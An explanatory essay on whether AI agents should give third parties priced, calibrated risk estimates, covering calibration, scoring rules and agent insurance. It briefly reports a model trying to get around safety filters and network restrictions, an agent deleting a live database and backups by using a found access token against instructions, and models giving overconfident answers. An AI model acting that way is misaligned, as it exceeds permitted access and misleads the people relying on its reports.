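# Should AI models report risk estimates that third parties can price and rely on?

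## Who bears the risk when an AI system acts, and what a risk report is

An AI agent is a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, works out a plan and carries it out with little or no human supervision. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers and handle payments. The firm that chooses an agent benefits from its work, but others often bear the losses from its mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers might cover such systems. It separates damage to the owner's data and operations from harm to a business partner, customer or member of the public who then sues. The cases it cites range from refund policies that AI systems made up in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026.

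Suppose a bookkeeping firm lets an agent pay its clients' suppliers. The agent copies an account number from a forged invoice and sends a client's money to a stranger. The client loses the money, the real supplier is still unpaid, and if the client has fraud insurance, the insurer may have to cover the loss. None of them chose the agent or watched it work, and none could have known that this payment was riskier than the agent's other payments that morning. They are the risk bearers, the people and firms that lose money or suffer harm if the system fails. The bookkeeping firm, which runs the agent and sells its work, is the operator.

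Should the agent have given the risk bearers a probability of failure accurate enough to price and act on? A risk report of this kind has to give the probability that a defined failure will occur, the size of the loss, and the conditions under which the figure holds. For example, it could give a 3% chance that this payment reaches the wrong account and a loss of $1,000 if it does, provided the supplier's details came from the client's own records. At present, people mostly get a warning. ChatGPT carries a general disclaimer that users should check important facts, as OpenAI (2025) noted in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Because the disclaimer is the same under every answer, it doesn't help users decide which answers to check, and an insurer can't use it to set a premium. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk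 from agents is unpriced because it falls within older cyber and liability policies that neither explicitly cover it nor exclude it.

### Who could make the report

The model could report on each task as it does it. It has access to the invoice, including the bank details that changed since last month, so it can give a different estimate for every payment. It has much less information about what happens next. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes, in a different context, that a model has only the current interaction to go on and rarely has information about how its work will be used or what safeguards surround it. The agent may have good grounds for doubting an account number but no information about whether a clerk reviews every payment above $500 or whether the bank would stop the transfer. It is therefore better placed to estimate the chance that the account number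 is wrong than the chance that the client loses money.

The operator, here the bookkeeping firm, could report on its service. It knows about the clerk, and it can count from its records how many of last year's payments went astray and what each one cost. But its figure is an average, so it is the same for the forged invoice as for the monthly electricity bill. The figure also comes from the party trying to sell the service.

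Developers, the companies that train the models, could report on a model as a whole, and to some extent they already do. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, puts the overall risk from misaligned behavior at "very low", a judgment in words with no price. The card also gives a frequency. In Anthropic's internal use, the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If that rate carried over to an operator whose agent produced a million outputs, the operator should expect fewer than 100 such attempts. Whether any of them would cost a client money depends on what the operator had connected the agent to, which Anthropic can't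 know in advance.

These figures can differ widely without any of them being wrong. The model might estimate a 30% risk for one invoice while the operator reports that 0.2% of its payments fail. A client deciding whether to phone the supplier needs the 30%, but an insurer covering a year of the firm's payments could make good use of the 0.2%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A risk estimate can be good in one respect and bad in another. Suppose 20 out of 100 payments go to the wrong account, a higher rate than any firm would accept, but one that keeps the arithmetic simple. Fifty of the payments are routine, and 2 of those fail. The other 50 are unusual in some way, and 18 of those fail. Before the payments go out, three hypothetical forecasters each state a probability of failure for every payment.

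| Forecaster | Stated for each routine payment (2 of 50 fail) | Stated for each unusual payment (18 of 50 fail) | Failures the forecasts add up to | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 20% | 20 | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.4% | 3.6% | 2 | 18 points | 0.75 |
| Cleo | 4% | 36% | 20 | 0 points | 0.75 |

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Ana is calibrated because exactly 20% of the payments she puts at 20% fail. Cleo is also calibrated, at both of the probability levels she uses. Ben is not, because 36% of the payments he puts at 3.6% fail.

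Discrimination is how well the numbers separate the cases that fail from the cases that succeed, regardless of whether the numbers are too high or too low overall. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure received a higher stated risk than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Here there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one failure and one success. Ben and Cleo each rank 864 pairs correctly and tie on 672, so each scores (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75. Ana ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

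If each failure costs $1,000, the real loss is $20,000. An insurer who believed Ben would expect to pay out $2,000 and charge accordingly, and the mistake could ruin it. Ana would have given the insurer the right total. But suppose a clerk has time to call 50 suppliers before the payments go out. With Ana's list, the clerk can only pick at random and will catch 10 of the 20 failures on average. With Ben's list, the clerk calls about the unusual payments and catches 18. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC the less useful measure in deployment because it depends only on the ranking. That seems right for anyone setting a price, but not for the clerk, who needs the ranking to decide which suppliers to call.

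Ben's fault is also easier to fix than Ana's, because multiplying his forecasts by ten turns them into Cleo's. Ana's forecasts give no basis for ranking the payments, so no formula can turn them into Cleo's.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in a single number. One sorts the forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For Ben that is 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 32.4 = 18 percentage points. Ana and Cleo both score a perfect zero, which shows the weakness of the measure. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a forecaster can push ECE toward zero just by quoting the overall average every time. They add that the result changes with the choice of groups, which researchers rarely justify.

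Calibration is also a property of many forecasts together. If Cleo gives a payment a 4% chance of failing and it fails, that alone doesn't show that her estimate was wrong. An insurer that covers thousands of payments can check whether they fail about as often as she estimated, but a client with a single payment has to rely on someone else's check.

Whether a model's numbers look more like Ben's or Cleo's depends partly on its training. After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model goes through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF pushes the model toward answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that such training harms calibration even where it improves accuracy, relying on measurements that OpenAI published for GPT-4.

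### What developers ask of their models, and what they publish

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI had gone a little further in its March essay, which listed "communicating uncertainty well" among the skills on which trust in more autonomous systems will depend, and "calibrated expression of uncertainty" among the behaviors that may need their own training techniques.

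A model can be truthful about its uncertainty without giving a risk report. If it answers "I'm not sure about this account number", the client still cannot tell whether one such payment in three is likely to go wrong or one in three hundred. A model can also give a sincere estimate that is badly calibrated, if it believes its 3.6% as firmly as Ben does.

OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, which determines who can change the setting. A few rules are fixed and most are defaults, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this remains so after the October 2026 revision. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) lists "Express uncertainty" in the February 2025 Spec as a guideline, the weakest grade, which context can override without an explicit instruction. "Do not lie" was one grade higher. The 2026 revision moved a neighboring rule, on controlling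 and communicating the side effects of the model's actions, from the fixed grade to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the change in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but also reports Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

In this scheme, only instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users count. In the bookkeeping case, the firm is a developer or a user, but the client, the supplier and the insurer are neither. According to Newsroom America's summary of the revised Spec, minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The model should therefore weigh these third parties' interests, but that doesn't give them a claim to be told the probability of harm. OpenAI concedes that its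 models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

Anthropic aims its post-training at the values in Claude's constitution, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules for its emphasis on character and virtue. In the system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to those values, but also that it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The high score for good character therefore did not rule out overconfidence, which would make a risk report unreliable.

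Outsiders can seldom tell from release documents how large that fault is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine give results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reports calibration. The one exception they found was the earlier GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI showed how RLHF had affected the model's calibration. Later releases did not continue the practice. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review runs to about May 2026.

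The Opus 5 card came out after that, and the five tests in its chapter on honesty show what developers measure instead of comparing stated probabilities with what happened. In one test, the model answers factual questions without web access, and its score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Opus 5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also more wrong ones. Another test, MASK, measures sincerity by checking whether the model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. A third, "Overconfidence", gives the model an unfamiliar command-line tool and checks whether it reads the documentation before running a command that could change something. Opus 5 came close to the maximum score on this test, although Anthropic reports in the same document that the model has unwarranted confidence about its answers.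 Both can be true because looking before acting and knowing how likely one is to be wrong are separate abilities. The other two tests concern flawed data and careless investigation.

### Two positions

One view is that whoever puts an agent to work owes a usable risk estimate to the people exposed to its mistakes, because they cannot watch the agent or inspect its reasoning and did not agree to the arrangement. The model is often the only party that has looked at a particular invoice, so if it detects any sign of a problem, that information is worth money to the client and is lost unless the model reports it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. On this view, the tone of an answer already works as a risk report, though nobody has tested it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense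 propose only that a calibration score be printed beside every benchmark result. The claim that third parties are owed an estimate goes further and rests on a moral premise, that someone who imposes a risk on others should tell them how big it is.

Opponents argue that the price should be based on outside measurement rather than on a model's report about itself. Whatever led the agent to accept a forged invoice may also lead it to rate the invoice as safe, so its estimate is likely to be wrong just when the client needs it. The operator also gains from a low estimate. An independent tester can send a thousand forged invoices through the agent and count how many it pays, and someone else can repeat the test. Trout and colleagues recommend something close to this. They would have insurers use scores from performance evaluations as a pricing input in place of loss records, which do not yet exist,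 and adjust the price for the system's specifications and safeguards. They base the idea on penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its computers before criminals do. Such a score is an average, like Ana's 20%, so the clerk can't use it to decide which supplier to call. Defenders of outside measurement can accept that, since an insurer covering the whole year's payments mainly needs the total to be right.

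## Defining the event, the loss and the conditions

A risk estimate, whether it comes from the model or from an outside tester, has to be the probability of a specific event. Suppose a hosting firm uses an agent to move its customers' databases to new servers. Before one migration, the agent tells the customer, "I am 94% confident." The remaining 6% could be the chance that the agent's program crashes, that some records go missing, or that the customer's shop is offline on Monday morning. Nobody can price the risk until someone has settled what counts as a failure, who decides whether one has happened, how much time the customer has to discover it, how much a failure costs, what the agent may do and under whose supervision, and which past migrations serve as the comparison.

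Now suppose that a failed migration costs the customer $50,000. The agent reports a 2% chance of failure, but 6% of migrations of this kind fail. The customer therefore expects to lose $1,000 on average when the right figure is $3,000. Over 1,000 migrations, the reports add up to 20 failures and $1 million in losses, while about 60 failures occur and cost $3 million. A complete risk report for one migration could look like this:

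| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work covered | Moving one customer's order database to a new server |
| Failure | Any record missing or wrongly changed, or the database offline for more than four hours |
| Who decides | An independent auditor, who compares the new database with a sealed copy of the old one |
| Deadline | The failure comes to light within 30 days of the migration |
| Probability | 2%, stated before the work starts |
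| Loss | $50,000 to the customer, for repairs and lost sales |
| Permissions and supervision | The agent can read the old database and write to the new one, but has no access to backups; an engineer approves the final switch |
| Comparison cases | Customer databases that the same agent has migrated under the same permissions |
| Model version | The exact model and settings; the report lapses if either changes |

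If any one of these rows were missing, the 2% could be right or wrong depending on what the reader assumed. For example, if the chance of a failure coming to light within 30 days is 6%, and a third of those failures come to light on the first day, then 2% is correct for 24 hours but too low for 30 days. The agent's report specifies 30 days, so the agent can't defend the 2% as a 24-hour estimate.

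### What counts as failure, and who decides

Counting a migration as failed only when the software reports an error, as the hosting firm might prefer, could miss failures. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) points out that a database query can run without errors and still group records by the wrong key or leave out a filter. Tests can miss failures too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 agent runs, mostly code that worked as tested but neglected security.

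Failures like these tend to surface late. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated tests. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the tests and health checks showed nothing wrong during most of them. This is one researcher's count on one system. A customer whose database lost a few hundred orders could easily notice only when closing the month's accounts. A longer deadline would include more of these cases, but it would also include damage from other causes, such as the customer's own staff, and delay comparing the forecast with the outcome.

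Software can sometimes determine whether a promise was broken. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), the operator deposits money to back a set of promises, each written as a rule that software can check against a log of the agent's actions. A customer who suspects a breach files a claim, and an independent verifier runs the rule on the log. If the operator doesn't produce a matching log within three days, the customer wins. This works only for objective rules, such as "no table deleted without recorded approval." The customer cares about whether the database works properly, but that isn't objective enough to serve as a rule.

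On three sets of test tasks, the rules caught at least one breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. The share rose to 79.8% after Hua and colleagues changed some of the agents' software to record approvals and similar events in a fixed format. With those changes, the rules also raised false alarms in 7.4% of clean runs, which matters a great deal when failures are rare. Across all 1,000 migrations, a checker with the same error rates would flag about 48 of the 60 failures and about 70 of the 940 sound migrations. The recorded failure rate would be nearly 12%, twice the real one, and most of the recorded failures would be false alarms. Someone would have to recheck every flagged case before using the count to judge the agent's 2% estimate.

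Human judges disagree as well. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below an automated grader's pass rate. METR made the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests written to check one particular fix can be too strict for a general standard, so the automated grader isn't a safe standard either. Naming the judge in advance stops either party from picking one after seeing the result, though it doesn't make the verdict correct.

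### From an agent's actions to a customer's loss

The probability that an agent did its task correctly can't be used as a probability of loss, because a wrong answer and a loss are different events. An agent can ruin a migration on a test copy without causing anyone a loss. It can also follow its instructions exactly and take an online shop down because the instructions were wrong.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to connect the two. Their unit of analysis is one customer, one task and the trace (the log of what the agent did). They sort each action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing or deleting, and score how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any damage. The irreversibility score multiplies the others. Reading a file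 scores 0, changing a database entry that can be rolled back scores 0.2, and a permanent deletion scores 1, so an agent that only reads adds nothing to the risk score, whatever its other scores. They then use the customer's circumstances to convert the risk score into money, so the same action counts for much more when the customer has $250,000 at stake than when the customer has $2,000.

The expected insurance claim is

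L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the probability of a loss, S its size, D the deductible that the customer pays first, C the most the insurer will pay, and ρ the share that the customer keeps. The factor v, between 0 and 1, is a discount for how well the evidence ties the loss to the agent. E stands for the average over possible loss sizes. Suppose the hosting firm's customer has a policy with a $5,000 deductible, a $40,000 limit and a 10% share, and v is 0.9. A $50,000 loss leaves $45,000 after the deductible, which the limit cuts to $40,000. At the true 6%, the expected claim is 0.06 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $40,000 = $1,944, against an expected loss to the customer of $3,000. A figure that is right for the insurer would thus understate the customer's risk by about a third.

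One of Xu and colleagues' worked cases closely resembles the hosting example. A coding agent's task is to fix how a program reads dates and then run a migration on a live database. Its first six actions only read files. The seventh edits the program and the eighth tests it, at which point the estimated chance of failure is 5.9%. The ninth is the migration, which would overwrite live records without a trial run, and the estimate rises to 22.6%. If the operator set a stop threshold of 15%, the agent halts before any record changes.

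The jump depends heavily on how the scores are combined. The formula mixes the average score of all actions with the score of the worst ones, which here means the migration alone. The paper's general loss model averages the worst fifth of the actions, or two out of ten here, which would put the estimate at about 13% and let the migration go ahead. The default formula also gives 4.7% to a log that contains only reading, more than twice what the hosting firm's agent reports for a whole migration. Xu and colleagues expect users to refit the formula with outcomes from their own field.

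Their evidence supports the ranking more than the dollar amounts. On 5,000 logs of coding agents, the score reached an AUROC of 0.637, only modestly better than chance. An expert who reviewed 300 labeled logs changed only five labels, but fully agreed with the stated reason for the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly agreed in the rest. There were no paid insurance claims for such losses to check the labels against, so the dollar amounts are based on public incidents and assumptions.

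Even when the parties agree on the loss, it can fall under several policies. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that the same AI loss might be a cyber incident, a technology error or a failure of professional services, depending on who describes it. If the customer's cyber policy covers only break-ins, it may not cover a migration that an authorized agent got wrong, so the chance of a payout could be close to zero even though the chance of a loss is 6%.

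### Permissions, supervision and the model version

The same model can pose a much larger risk when it has access to a payment system than when it drafts text for an editor. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) therefore recommends that insurers ask what authority a firm has delegated to an agent, which approvals the firm requires and which systems the agent can modify. The paper treats the degree of autonomy as a main factor in the price because it affects how often losses occur and how large they are.

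A written instruction is not enough to fill in this field. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, said that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had reportedly been told not to touch the live system, but it found an access token, created for another purpose, that let it do so. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that only limits built into the software or its access rights should get full credit. It gives human approval partial credit, citing an Anthropic analysis in which users approved most requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. In the hosting firm's report, the agent's lack of access to backups therefore counts for more than the engineer's approval.

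Model updates create another gap in the evidence. If the hosting firm's supplier replaces the model, the 6% applies to the old version, and there are no past cases for the new one. Leung and colleagues recommend a permanent record of each run, with the model version, settings, prompts and actions. The record can't show how often the new model will fail, but it lets the auditor match each failure to the right version.

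### Which past cases to compare with

Suppose 6% of all migrations fail, but the rate is 15% for very large databases and 1% for customers who have migrated before. Tomorrow's customer has a very large database and has migrated before, and no past customer fits both descriptions. The reference-class problem arises because each of the three percentages is the correct frequency for a group that includes tomorrow's migration.

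Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, explain why more data can't settle which comparison group to use for a single case. No other case is identical in every respect to tomorrow's, and any wider group requires choosing which similarities matter. *On Individual Risk* (2014) likewise finds no unambiguous solution, though it allows that people can make reasonable choices, defend them, and test many forecasts together. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a problem, because it treats a probability as a model's prediction and not as a hidden property of the event. Different models can then give different numbers without contradiction. Even if that is right philosophically, the customer and the insurer still have to agree which number goes into the contract. The 6% here is "true" only as the long-run failure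 rate of the comparison cases in the report.

The difficulty shrinks when there are many predictions. Suppose two forecasting models often disagree. Roth and Tolbert collect the cases in which one model gives a clearly higher risk than the other and measure the fraction that fail. The models' average risk estimates for those cases can't both match that fraction, so at least one model is wrong about them, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Accuracy can't improve forever, so repeating the process soon leaves two models that rarely disagree by much.

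They estimate that bringing two decent models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases takes up to about 34,000 past cases. That is too many cases for the hosting firm, and a 5-point tolerance is too coarse, because 2% and 6% are only 4 points apart. At a tolerance of 2 points, the same rough formula gives more than 800,000 cases. The firm could learn from a few hundred migrations that 2% is too low on average, but it would have to rely on judgment about what makes migrations fail to decide which customers should get an estimate of 1% and which should get 15%.

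### Choosing the form of the report

As with the bookkeeping firm's payments, the customer needs a report on each task and the insurer needs one on the whole portfolio. The portfolio report also needs to give the chance that many migrations fail together, which a task report can omit. If failures were independent, 1,000 migrations, each with a 6% chance of failure, would nearly always produce between 40 and 80 failures. But one faulty model update could break hundreds in a night, even if the long-run average stayed at 6%.

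A single probability is the easiest form to check against outcomes. A range, such as 1% to 8%, better shows the uncertainty when there are few past cases, but an operator could make it so wide that no result would count against it. Neither form shows how much the size of the loss can vary. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that even leading models corrupted an average of 25% of document content over long simulated workflows, through infrequent but severe errors. Suppose migrations carry a 5% chance of losing $20,000 and a 1% chance of losing $200,000. The chance of failure is still 6% and the average failure still costs $50,000, but a customer with $60,000 in the bank would want to know that a $200,000 loss is possible. Where losses vary this much, the report should give a distribution, with a probability for each size of loss.

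An earlier estimate is more useful but draws on less information. Before the work starts, the customer can still refuse and the insurer can still set a premium, but the agent hasn't seen the database's contents. During the work, a new estimate can stop the agent before it does something irreversible, as in the 15% threshold case. Afterward, the estimate can only guide inspection and repairs, since an insurer won't sell cover for a failure that may already have happened. The hosting firm could use all three if it reports them separately and doesn't replace the 2% with a later figure after something goes wrong.

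Reports can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose the agent gives each of 100 migrations a 22% chance of failing, and the firm stops each one and fixes the problem before proceeding. Perhaps 4 then fail instead of 22, and the agent seems to have exaggerated, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the fixes. A report of 2% can also persuade the engineer to skip the final check, so that more migrations fail than predicted. Each probability therefore has to apply to a stated course of action, and the auditor should score it only against migrations that followed that course. This leaves high estimates largely untested, because the firm has good reason not to run those migrations unchanged. It could run some of them on copies of the database, where a failure would not harm the customer.

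## Scoring reports so that the true probability scores best

Once a migration's 30-day deadline has passed, the auditor knows the probability the agent stated and whether the migration failed. To grade the agent over many migrations, the auditor needs a formula that compares the two. But some reasonable-looking formulas give an agent a better grade for reporting a probability other than its real estimate.

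Weather forecasters met this problem first. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau observed that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast the grading system favored than to predict the weather. He proposed grading each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is now called the Brier score, and lower is better. Brier's version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the numbers. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

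### Two proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose that a migration fails with probability p and the agent reports q. The score is (1 − q)² if the migration fails and q² if it succeeds, so the expected score is

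p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent's report doesn't affect the last term. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent scores best by reporting the true probability.

The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what actually happened. It is −ln q if the migration fails and −ln(1 − q) if it succeeds. The expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when it is above p, so the expected score is again lowest at q = p.

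There are infinitely many other proper rules. Leonard Savage described their general form in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005; journal version 2007) gave a rigorous version in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. On a graph, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score, p(1 − p), forms an arch as p goes from 0 to 1. The expected score of an agent that always reports 2% is 0.0004 + 0.96p, a straight line that touches the arch at p = 2% and lies above it everywhere else. Any curve that bends like this arch produces a proper rule in the same way, and apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule comes from such a curve.

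A proper scoring rule can't make an agent's estimate correct. An agent that believes the risk is 2% expects its best score from reporting 2%. But if 6% of migrations fail, its average score will eventually be worse than that of an agent that reports 6%, so the rule also rewards better information. The argument for honest reporting assumes that whoever makes the report cares only about the score, which may not be true of an operator that sells more migrations by quoting a low risk.

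### What reporting 2% costs when the risk is 6%

In the hosting example, the expected Brier score is 0.0564 for the honest report of 6% and 0.0580 for the report of 2%. The difference is (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016. The expected logarithmic scores are about 0.227 and 0.254, a difference of 0.027.

The Brier penalty depends only on the distance between the report and the truth, so it penalizes reporting 2% for a 6% risk exactly as much as reporting 46% for a 50% risk. For an insurer that charges the expected loss, these are very different mistakes. It would collect 92% of what it pays out in the 50% case, but only a third in the 6% case. The logarithmic score distinguishes them, with a penalty of 0.027 in the 6% case and about 0.003 in the 50% case. It also penalizes underestimating a rare failure more than overestimating it by the same amount. The penalty for reporting 10% instead of 6% is 0.010,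 less than half the penalty for reporting 2%. This suits an insurer, which may lose customers if it charges too much but can go bankrupt if it charges too little.

The logarithmic score is also much noisier, so it does not expose the mistake 17 times faster. If three or fewer of the first 100 migrations fail, the agent that reported 2% scores better than an honest one under both rules. With a true risk of 6%, this happens about 14% of the time. Over 1,000 migrations, the chance that the 2% report scores better is well below 1% under either rule. For rare failures, the number of past cases therefore matters more than the choice between these two scores.

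The logarithmic score also has no upper limit. If an agent reports 0% and the migration fails, its score is infinite, and its average stays infinite however many later migrations succeed. An auditor could set a minimum report of 0.1%, which caps the penalty for a failure at 6.9. Developers who use scoring rules as training rewards face the same problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score partly because it is bounded.

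### A penalty that rewards false certainty

The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome seems an even simpler score, but the arithmetic shows that using it as a training penalty would inflate a model's confidence. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, suggests adding such a penalty to the reward in RLHF to prevent that inflation, but doesn't test the idea.

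Suppose a model is right 94% of the time and reports confidence r. The penalty is 1 − r when it is right and r when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

0.94(1 − r) + 0.06r = 0.94 − 0.88r.

The expected penalty keeps falling as r rises to 1. An honest report of 94% has an expected penalty of 0.113, while a claim of certainty has one of 0.06. Sahoo correctly notes that the penalty is smallest when the stated confidence exactly matches the outcome, but the outcome is always 0 or 1, so only a claim of certainty can match it.

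The table shows the expected scores for a migration whose true risk of failure is 6%. Lower is better in every column.

| Reported risk of failure | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0600 | infinite | 0.0600 |
| 2% | 0.0580 | 0.254 | 0.0776 |
| 6% | 0.0564 | 0.227 | 0.1128 |
| 10% | 0.0580 | 0.237 | 0.1480 |

If the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, 0% is the best report for every risk below 50%. An agent that learned to minimize this penalty would report 0% for a migration with a 1% risk and for one with a 15% risk, so customers could not tell from the reports which migration was riskier or how large either risk was. For a yes-or-no event, this penalty is a version of the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery warn is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal".

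### Scores as averages over the people who use them

Customers need to know whether to take a precaution, and have no direct interest in squared errors. Suppose the hosting firm offers a full rehearsal on a copy of the database for $2,000, and the rehearsal would catch any fault before it caused damage. Since a failure costs $50,000, the rehearsal is worth buying if the risk is above 2,000 / 50,000 = 4%. If the true risk is 6% but the reported risk is 2%, the customer declines the rehearsal and faces an expected loss of $3,000. With an accurate report, the customer would have spent $2,000 on the rehearsal instead, so the wrong report costs $1,000 on average.

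The mistake harms only customers whose threshold lies between 2% and 6%. If the rehearsal cost $500, the threshold would be 1%, and the customer would buy it whichever report they received. At $5,000, the threshold would be 10%, and the customer would decline it either way.

An auditor who doesn't know the customers' thresholds can average over all of them. Let the $50,000 loss be one unit of money, so that a customer with threshold t pays t for the rehearsal. The customer buys it if the report q is at least t. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, a customer who skips the rehearsal before a failure loses 1 − t, and one who buys it before a success wastes t. With all thresholds from 0 to 1 weighted equally, the average cost is

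- if the migration fails: ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)² / 2
- if the migration succeeds: ∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q² / 2

These are half the Brier score. If each threshold instead has the weight 1 / (t(1 − t)), the integrals become −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the logarithmic score. Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is an average of this kind, with only the weights differing. Such a score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight.

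In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a version for language models. In their setup, a model answers a question only if its confidence is at least the user's threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and declining to answer earns 2t − 1, the expected score from answering with confidence t. Averaged over equally weighted thresholds, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. This rewards the model both for being right and for reporting its confidence honestly.

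The averaging also explains why the Brier score seems to penalize the 2% report so little. Averaged over all thresholds, the report costs a customer only 0.0008 × $50,000 = $40 per migration. But most of those thresholds are unrealistic. A 60% threshold, for example, means a $30,000 rehearsal, and no sensible customer would consider paying that to avoid a 6% chance of losing $50,000. If customers' thresholds are spread evenly between 1% and 10%, the average cost is about $444. Precautions against rare, costly failures tend to be cheap compared with the loss, so the thresholds that matter are usually low. The Brier score gives the range from 1% to 10% less than half the weight of the range from 40% to 60%, while the logarithmic score gives it about three times the weight.

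Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, recommend averaging only over thresholds that users could plausibly have. That seems sensible for the hosting firm, but if the range stops at 10%, an agent gains nothing by distinguishing a 12% risk from a 40% risk, so the score is proper but no longer strictly proper. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that proper scores were rare. Accuracy, the most common measure at two of the conferences, is equivalent to a single threshold of 50%. An agent that predicted success for every migration would therefore be 94% accurate but of no use to a customer deciding about a rehearsal.

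### What calibration guarantees, and why a low ECE can mislead

Customers usually see the report but not the evidence behind it. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain that if the reports are calibrated, people who have only the reports can do no better than to treat them as the true probabilities. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) divides this into two guarantees. A customer who follows calibrated reports over many migrations will lose, on average, what the reports predicted ("no surprises"), and could not have lost less by using the same reports differently ("no regrets").

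Full calibration is more than most users need. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced a weaker standard, decision calibration. The forecaster chooses a set of decisions, and users must be able to calculate their expected loss correctly from the forecasts for each one. For customers with a 4% threshold, migrations reported below 4% must fail as often, on average, as the reports predict, and so must migrations reported above 4%. If the agent swapped its reports for some 1% cases and an equal number of 3% cases, it would harm customers with a 2% threshold but not those with a 4% threshold. A hosting firm that promised decision calibration would have to state which thresholds the promise covers.

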